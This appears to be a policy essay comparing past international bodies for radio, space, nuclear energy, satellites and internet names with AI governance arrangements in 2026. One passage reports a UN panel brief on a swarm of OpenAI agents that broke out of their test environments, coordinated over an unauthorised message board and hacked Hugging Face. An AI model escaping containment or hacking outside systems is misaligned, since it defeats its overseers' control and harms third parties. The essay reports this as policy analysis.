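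The superpowers also set the timetable. On 17 June 1966 they agreed that the Legal Subcommittee would meet in Geneva in under four weeks to negotiate the treaty. Chad attended none of that year's sessions, and Sierra Leone missed half of those held by the subcommittee. Washington and Moscow settled the main points in private and then consulted their allies. The Americans went first to Britain, Canada and Australia. India and the African members did not see the drafts until the committee received them. In December the *New York Times* printed the final text four days before UN staff received it, and the Assembly's political committee approved it within two days of getting copies.

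Krishna Rao of India had written a complete rival treaty that July. The Lebanese delegate feared it would upset the superpowers' talks and persuaded Rao not to submit it, and nobody has found a copy. Under the consensus rule, India could have blocked the official text, but it would then have taken the blame for leaving space without any law, an outcome poorer countries had most reason to fear.

*The Province of All Mankind* finds that poorer countries had more influence in the same negotiations. Brazil succeeded in having the promise to benefit all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development" moved from the preamble to Article I, where it would be binding. Article II responded to a widespread fear that space would be the next target of colonial claims. The book also credits poorer countries with getting the superpowers to take seriously their concerns about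 the economy and war, though most of the poorer countries' proposals failed.

The reply has some merit, but the gains were mostly in wording. The Senate accepted Brazil's clause only after recording that it created no duty to share anything. Both superpowers had wanted the ban on territorial claims from the start. The clause on contamination supports the reply better. India had pressed for binding precautions, and NASA advised American negotiators to accept the Soviet wording because it would reassure non-aligned countries and avoid stricter rules. India had no part in drafting the clause, but the drafters anticipated its objections and gave it a little of what it wanted.

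It is harder to know what a more open process would have produced. Galloway argues that a majority vote achieves little when carrying out the decision depends on the money and expertise of the countries that lost. In 1982, for example, the General Assembly adopted principles on satellite television by 107 votes to 13, over Western opposition. The principles required a broadcaster's government to reach agreement with the receiving country, but Western governments did not accept that obligation. More delegates from Africa and Asia might well have won firmer rules on contamination or data sharing, which would have required little of the superpowers, but they could hardly have made the superpowers take their military satellites out of orbit.

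### A hundred members and one objection

COPUOS now has more than 100 members. The full committee and its scientific and legal subcommittees meet every year, and the committee reports to the General Assembly. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs provides the staff and keeps a public register of objects that states have launched. The office is the closest thing the UN has to a space agency, but it cannot license or inspect satellites or order anyone to move one.

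Consensus becomes harder to reach as the committee grows. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the rest, the text would pass about 75 per cent of the time among 28 members and 37 per cent among 100. Real governments do not object at random. In an average year since 2009, about 19 per cent of members have been absent and another 27 per cent have attended without speaking. Chad and Sierra Leone are still among the frequent absentees. Enlarging the committee has therefore given more countries the power to block a text, but not nearly as many have joined in writing it.

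Since the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the main space powers never ratified, the committee has produced voluntary texts but no treaties. In 2019, after nine years of work, it adopted 21 guidelines for keeping space usable, on matters such as sharing data about orbits and avoiding collisions. States can choose to carry them out through their own licensing rules. A working group is now drafting principles on space mining and is due to finish in 2027.

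### The Artemis Accords

In October 2020, before the committee had agreed about mining, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a short set of principles for civil activity on the Moon and beyond. NASA and the State Department led the drafting, according to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords*. Other countries may sign the finished text, but none can delay it by objecting.

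Most of the Accords repeat the Outer Space Treaty or add practical promises, such as publishing scientific data and making equipment compatible. Two provisions go further. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself the national appropriation that the treaty's Article II forbids, and they agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. The Accords are not legally binding, and no secretariat or tribunal applies them. The signatories meet to work out details, most recently at a workshop in Lima in May 2026, according to NASA (2026).

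The Artemis Accords had 59 signatories in October 2025. By late September 2026 they had 76, after Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). India, once the superpowers' most persistent critic in the committee, signed in 2023.

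The number of signatories overstates how much these countries have agreed to do. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) notes that a government can sign without having a space programme or taking part in America's return to the Moon, so many can please Washington by signing without giving anything up. Still, what states say and do under a treaty can influence how lawyers read it. If 78 governments accept that mining is lawful and nobody acts on a different view, the American reading of Article II will be hard to displace, even if the committee never endorses it.

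China and Russia have not signed the Accords and are planning their own lunar base with other partners. Both groups are interested in the Moon's south pole, where permanently shadowed craters hold ice. If the United States declared a safety zone around one of those craters, the Accords would not oblige a Chinese crew to respect it. Both sides would have to rely on the 1967 treaty, which requires them to show "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

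## When have governments refused an international body or taken its powers back?

The ITU and the Outer Space Treaty have both lasted for decades, but a theory based only on such successes would be hard to refute. Nearly every international body that survived dealt with large spillovers, but spillovers may have been just as large where governments refused a body, in which case they explain little. The record of refusals is patchy because governments seldom document bodies they never seriously considered. The four cases below all reached at least the stage of a detailed proposal.

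### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping nuclear energy peaceful. In a speech to its first meeting on 14 June, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest.

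The Authority's ownership of plants was meant to make inspection easier. A reactor produces plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so an inspector at a national plant has to guess what the government intends. If only the Authority may run such plants, any other plant is proof of a violation. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had worked out this argument in March, concluding that inspecting nationally run plants would not be an adequate safeguard.

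Baruch added penalties. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore argued that punishment had to be quick and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

In return for this control, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, points out in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Authority's first job was a world survey of uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up a weapon. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban's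 ratification, and each state would punish its own offenders. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, about half a dozen.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to go first, for military reasons. The Americans were cutting their conventional forces and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American nuclear attack. Inspection would therefore have made it more vulnerable even if nobody cheated, a risk that the simple theory of monitoring leaves out.

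The veto was almost as hard to settle. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN, and on the commission it could count only on Poland's support. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the principles of the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still block it.

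In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further, proposing that states keep their own nuclear plants while an international commission inspected all of them periodically and investigated suspected violations. It still insisted that the ban on weapons take effect first. The majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission rejected the offer in April 1948, and a month later the commission reported that it was deadlocked. Goldschmidt helped to write the rejection, which called it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce nuclear weapons without assurance that every nation would be prevented from making them. He notes that 127 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1986, renouncing nuclear weapons without that assurance.

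He wonders whether the West missed a chance. He doubts that either power would have given up the bomb, but thinks serious talks might have kept both arsenals small. Soviet documents suggest even this was optimistic. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved the idea of permanent inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister, Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving it out. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The United States was not very accommodating either. In the summer of 1946, while the commission was debating the plan, Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of nuclear energy until effective safeguards existed.

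### The weaker agency of 1957

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from countries with nuclear weapons and supply it for peaceful uses, to shrink the stockpiles available for weapons. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the scheme would spread weapons material around the world. Fischer, a historian of the agency, quotes the American official Gerard Smith as saying he had to explain to the Secretary of State that Molotov was better informed technically.

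The United States said it would go ahead without the Soviet Union and began drafting a statute with allies and uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955. Twelve countries, by then including India and Brazil, settled most of the text in eight weeks in early 1956. The new agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. Some proposals for AI use the IAEA as a model, but it had much less power than either plan of the 1940s would have given an international body.

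| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet plan, 1947 | IAEA, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or runs them | States keep them | States keep them |
| Inspection | Everywhere, including searches for secret plants | All national mines and plants, periodically | Projects the agency assists, or that states submit |
| Punishment | No veto | Security Council, with veto | Agency can penalise members; further action needs the Security Council, with veto |
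| Existing bombs | Given up once controls work | Destroyed before inspections begin | Not covered |

Joining the IAEA obliged a country only to pay its share of the budget. India wanted to run a reactor on natural uranium without inspectors, and it secured wording that limited inspectors' rights to those relevant to a particular project. India also devised the formula for the agency's board, which gave lasting seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and in each region. The board, not the full membership, controls most decisions about inspection.

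Eisenhower's stockpile plan failed almost at once. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly so that they could choose the recipients, and by the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries. The US arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by 1957 the agency was unlikely to take on any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had intended for it soon. Its main work began in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty started to require inspections in countries without nuclear weapons.

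### Intelsat

When Congress set up Comsat in 1962, it told the company to find foreign partners for a worldwide satellite system. Many in Congress thought such a system was a natural monopoly, meaning that one network could serve everyone more cheaply than several. In 1964 the partners founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly. Each country's telephone authority or company invested roughly in proportion to the traffic it expected, and its votes matched its investment. Comsat began with a 61 per cent share and also managed the system. It could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

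The other members accepted this as a temporary arrangement because the agreement provided for renegotiation after five years. By 1969 there were nearly 70 of them, and they wanted an organisation that the Americans did not run. The first head of the American delegation expected to finish in one conference. The talks took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who later led the delegation (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985).

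The 1971 agreement limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it owned. Comsat would manage the system under contract for six more years and then hand over to Intelsat's own staff. Washburn recalls that Comsat's chairman seemed to take this almost as a personal defeat. Others in the company saw that its majority would not last, because foreign traffic was growing faster than American traffic. By 1999 the American share had fallen to 22 per cent.

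The United States had also wanted Intelsat to be the only system, while European governments wanted the right to build their own. The compromise required any member planning a separate international system to consult Intelsat, which would judge whether the new system threatened "significant economic harm". Katkin (2005) describes this in *Communication Breakdown?* as a veto that Intelsat probably could not enforce. Washburn says the negotiators deliberately made Intelsat's findings advisory.

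For a while the United States could enforce Intelsat's findings because Europe depended on American rockets. In talks with a Belgian minister, an American official offered to assure launches for European satellites unless Intelsat had made a negative finding, according to a U.S. State Department record. The United States later launched the French and German satellite Symphonie, in 1974, only after both countries promised not to use it commercially. This gave Europe a strong reason to build its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

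The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in those years. It carried little international telephone traffic, so it would have had few votes. In November 1971 it and eight allies agreed to set up a rival, Intersputnik, with one vote for each member. Intersputnik stayed small, and by 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites as a customer.

The United States broke the Intelsat monopoly it had created. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that separate satellite systems were in the national interest. Two months later Intelsat passed a resolution, supported by all 109 members except the United States, urging members to stay out of any such system linking the United States and Europe. The FCC licensed competitors anyway. One of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988, the year that AT&T completed the first transoceanic fibre-optic cable. By 1996 cables carried three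 times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites on the overseas routes that Comsat served. Intelsat's history fits well with the argument in *Theory before Policy* that powerful countries often change international arrangements more by reorganising their own markets than by diplomacy, because other countries stop believing that the old bargain will last.

By the 1990s both Intelsat's competitors and its managers wanted to privatise it. The competitors objected to its exemption from taxes and lawsuits. An American appeals court had dismissed a rival's antitrust suit in 1991 because Intelsat and Comsat were immune. Intelsat's director general complained to Congress that it had to serve every part of the world without price discrimination and negotiate decisions among 143 members, while private rivals could pick their customers.

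Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would privatise, but Congress wanted to control how. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) says the United States could influence Intelsat but not control it. The committee therefore proposed barring Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and withdrawing the United States from the organisation if it did not privatise properly. The law that Congress passed in 2000 tied Intelsat's American licences to its privatisation, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and the former members' telephone companies received shares in it. Private investors bought the company in 2005 for $5 billion.

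A small treaty organisation remains. It owns no satellites, but it supervises contracts that require the company to keep serving poor countries that depend on it, at protected prices. Some of those countries feared that the company would drop them, or that the US government would order the company to cut off governments that US officials disliked. Katkin considers both dangers remote, partly because the contracts would remain in force if the company went bankrupt.

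### The Moon Agreement

COPUOS, the UN's space committee, finished another treaty by consensus in 1979. The Moon Agreement calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and requires its parties to set up an international mining regime when mining is about to become feasible. Poorer countries were to share in the benefits, with special consideration given to their needs and to countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. The negotiators left almost everything else for later, including what the regime could do, who would control it and how it would divide the proceeds.

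The American delegation had accepted the text of the Moon Treaty, but a campaign at home stopped the government from signing it. The L-5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space, published a critical analysis in October 1979, before the General Assembly had approved the treaty. Its members feared the treaty would create a body like the seabed authority that governments were then negotiating, which would mine for itself and could make companies share their technology. The society hired a lobbyist who had worked on the seabed talks, and its members wrote to Congress. The leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told the State Department that they opposed the treaty, and the administration dropped it.

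*How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space* (Geran 1985), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, repeats the main objections to the Moon Agreement. It says the agreement calls for an international public enterprise to develop the Moon's resources, but the agreement mentions no such enterprise. It also says other countries could search American bases on the Moon, but the Outer Space Treaty already allows visits to bases there. Opponents did, however, reasonably worry about joining a body whose powers nobody had defined. In the model by Alesina and colleagues, open-ended powers keep countries out of a union for the same reason.

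The campaign probably explains why the United States backed out so quickly, but not why the treaty failed everywhere else. The Soviet Union, which had no L-5 Society and no mining companies, never signed it, and neither did China, Japan or Britain. The agreement took effect in 1984 after five countries had ratified it. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left 17 parties, none of which had sent people into space on its own rockets.

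National laws took the place of the promised regime. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The American view that such mining is lawful then gained much wider support through the Artemis Accords. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords, so they have promised to help create an international regime while endorsing principles that don't require one.

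### Internet names and numbers

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. At the top of the system, a single list called the root records who runs each ending, such as .com or .fr. If two countries used different roots, the same name could lead to different websites, so everyone gains from using one list, whoever keeps it. Until 1998 an engineer in California, Jon Postel, kept the main records under a contract with the American government.

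In 1997 a group of internet engineers and international organisations, including the ITU, proposed moving management of new domain name endings to a body in Geneva. The ITU's secretary-general would hold the founding agreement and collect signatures. The American government objected, and in 1998 it called for a private non-profit corporation instead, which it expected to be quicker and more flexible than a treaty organisation. That corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was founded in California that September.

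The engineers had their own reasons to avoid the ITU. Many of its members ran telephone monopolies, which had backed a competing set of network standards in the 1980s. *Theory before Policy* describes ICANN as the product of pre-emptive American action, which gave control of the agenda to technical experts who shared a view of how networks should develop. Other governments could advise ICANN through a committee, but the US Commerce Department had to approve changes to the root. At a UN summit in 2005, many governments tried to end the special role of the US, but settled for an annual forum that can't make decisions.

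The argument reached the ITU in December 2012, when its members met in Dubai to revise their 1988 rules on international telephone services. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments rights over internet names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference attached a non-binding resolution saying that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. The draft treaty also contained articles on network security and spam, which Western governments feared would justify censorship.

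The ITU usually avoids votes, but on the second-last evening delegates voted 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to add a sentence about states' right of access to telecommunications. The United States then announced that it would not sign. In Dubai, 89 countries signed and 55 did not, including Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union. The new text did not bind the countries that refused, which stayed under the 1988 rules, and ICANN continued as before.

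The United States gave up its own role less than four years later. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had made that role harder to defend, and even ICANN's leaders called for a more international arrangement. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to let its contract with ICANN expire, but ruled out any plan to replace it with governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the move, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block it, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, but groups representing its users, technical organisations and governments can now jointly reject its budget or remove its directors.

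### What the four cases have in common

| | Spillovers | States able to act alone at first | Gain from cheating | Private interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very large | One, with another close behind | Very large | Weak |
| Intelsat | Moderate, since a call needs both ends | One | Small | Strong, first for it and later against |
| Moon Agreement | Small until somebody mines | Two | Small until somebody mines | Mostly hopes for the future |
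| Internet names | Large if the root splits | One | Small, since leaving cuts a country off | Strong |

Governments refused the Baruch Plan even though it dealt with the case where spillovers were largest, so large spillovers don't guarantee an international body. The refusal also contradicts the prediction that governments centralise more when the temptation to cheat is strong. That temptation led to a proposal for a very powerful authority, but it also made the authority dangerous to accept.

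Commercial opposition doesn't explain every case either. It helped end Intelsat, and Marconi's company had earlier held up the first radio treaty in the US Senate, but business had little to do with the deadlock of 1946–48. The number of states with the necessary technology matters mainly when it changes. Intelsat worked while only one country could build and launch the satellites, and it lost its purpose once several countries and many companies could.

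A state that can act alone tends to join an international body, and stay in it, while the body provides something the state could not otherwise get. In 1964 the United States needed foreign partners to build ground stations and connect calls. By the 1980s its companies could make those arrangements themselves. No country has yet needed anyone's permission to mine the Moon. In 1957 the two superpowers could support the IAEA because it might inspect other countries but not their own weapons plants. The same pattern holds for radio, since even the strongest state needs other countries to keep their transmitters off its frequencies.

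The end of American stewardship over internet names contradicts this pattern. Nobody could have forced the United States to let the contract expire, and ICANN gave it nothing new in return. The decision fits only if we count gains identified after the event, such as Washington having gained protection against a split root and given up little because it kept other governments out, and almost any decision would fit by that standard. Before 1984, the growth of foreign traffic, rockets and cables gave some indication that the United States would need Intelsat less, but no comparable figures pointed to the 2014 decision on internet names.

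## Which bodies govern AI, and who chose them?

The European Union is the only international body that can fine an AI company. Elsewhere, binding power over AI belongs to national or state governments. The United Nations has two AI bodies open to the whole world, but they can only publish research and hold discussions.

| Kind of body | Examples | Who chose it | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
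| Lawmakers and regulators | EU, China, California | Each government for its own territory, or the EU's members jointly | Forbid a use, demand documents, impose fines |
| Testing institutes | Britain's AI Security Institute, America's CAISI | Single governments | Test a model that the developer agrees to share |
| Clubs and summits | G7, Pax Silica | The host and its guests | Ask for promises |
| UN bodies | Scientific panel, Global Dialogue | The General Assembly | Publish evidence, invite it to speak |

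### Binding law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so it applies to American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent.

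In 2026 the EU finalised the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. The treaty requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government may apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other measures. National security is exempt. The parties meet to review progress, but no court or inspector enforces the treaty.

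Of the two leading AI powers, China regulates more tightly. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The United States does not require a federal licence for AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets officials designate the most capable models and provides for voluntary government access to them for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. President Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

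### Testing institutes and clubs

Several governments set up testing institutes after Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These institutes can find that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. CAISI may not see the models that developers submit under the June order, because the order gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies.

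The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in June 2026, and its leaders had a working lunch with AI company executives. The leaders agreed to work towards compatible rules for protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own framework for developers to report on their practices, although officials had updated it only a month earlier. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group whose 24 signatories cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals.

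The ITU has also taken on some AI work, as older bodies often do with new technologies. It runs a yearly summit, and in July 2026 it launched a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

The United States and China made a smaller arrangement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

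### How the UN got a panel and a Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus, as members had promised in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 declaration. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The United States did not call for a vote on the resolution, though that same morning it cast the only vote against a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

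The hardest question in the negotiations over the UN's AI panel was how much control governments should have over its scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, which fund much AI research, and from UN agencies, which were competing for money and mandates. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution without them.

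The UN picked the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Oweke notes that four of them work mainly for large American technology companies. When the list came before the Assembly in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped run a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*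 (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

In COPUOS, the UN's space committee, one objection would have stopped the panel. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so the United States could not block the panel there. But the majority could only create a body that did not need American cooperation. The panel can work from published research, whereas inspectors would need access to American data centres, which the Assembly cannot force the United States to grant.

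### The panel's first report

The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, governments that wait for clear evidence before they regulate may act too late. The report found that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were doubling their capacity for software work every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

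The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. At the rate given in the AI report, agents' capacity would double at least ten times in six years, so AI reports produced this way would be out of date when published. The slow procedure does have one advantage, which is that a government cannot easily disown a climate summary it has approved. No government has approved anything the AI panel wrote. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

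The panel publishes short briefs between its annual reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that one brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

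### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

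In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to obtain the computers, skills and institutions that AI requires, while most other groups put safety first. Among governments, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main group of developing countries. EJIL: Talk! thought access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

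The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects that countries must weigh; divides in computing power and skills call for investment; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these points, which is probably why they stayed in the summary. The co-chairs conceded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

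The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly has not yet authorised a third Dialogue.

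Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make a binding rule, license a model, inspect a data centre, force a company to hand over information or punish anyone. The Security Council can legally bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked it for safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

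### What the powers want

A month after letting the UN resolution pass, the United States rejected the idea behind it. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN meeting, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June 2026, the State Department offered an alternative it called "innovation sovereignty", under which countries would contribute to new technology through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Kratsios returned to the Security Council in September 2026 and argued that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new global structure.

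President Trump made the same case to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said AI was "almost completely good", though its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to the press pool report in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust", and that wording would leave more room for strict American rules. In both versions he also opposed anything that would control and stifle the technology.

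China supports international bodies and wants them to widen access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it a response to the Global South, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, not as an inspectorate. At the UN, China asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and promoted open-source models.

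This position suits China, whose developers give many of their models away, since wider access brings them users. It commits China to very little restraint. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But as long as the United States rejects such oversight outright, China does not have to show how much it would accept.

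The EU wants independent science and a forum open to everyone, in addition to its own law. In February, Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". In Geneva, the Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

The Group of 77 and China wants developing countries to be fully included in shaping the rules and to get help building their own capacity. Its delegate said in August 2025 that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that nobody should mistake this for compromise on those priorities. Developing countries made a similar demand in the 1970s, when they asked for orbital positions before the best ones were taken. At that time, they had votes in a body whose rules the satellite powers needed. They also have votes on AI, but no comparable body exists for it yet.

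### Three proposals for something stronger

The best-known proposal is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023 for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Its inspectors would audit developers, test their models and check their security.

Under joint licensing, governments would agree on standards and each would license its own developers. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips.

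Countries would develop advanced AI together in a shared laboratory, much as European states have run the physics laboratory CERN since 1954. The version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. A more modest laboratory would do only safety research and share the results.

### How AI compares with radio and space

| | Radio, 1906–27 | Space, 1967 | AI, 2026 |
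|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Mostly coordination | Restraint that cost little | Coordination on testing, perhaps collaboration on restraint |
| Can others observe use? | Yes, by listening | Launches yes, payloads partly | Large data centres yes, software hardly |
| Capable states | Many | Two | Two far ahead |
| Owners | Companies and ministries | Mostly governments | Mostly companies |

Some of what governments might agree on requires only coordination. Developers and regulators would gain from common tests and a shared format for reporting incidents, and a country that left such an arrangement would mainly inconvenience itself. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that a study comparing the United States, China, the EU and five other countries found overlap on how to measure advanced models and on testing them before release. A forum and a small staff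 could handle this coordination, as the bureau in Bern once did for radio.

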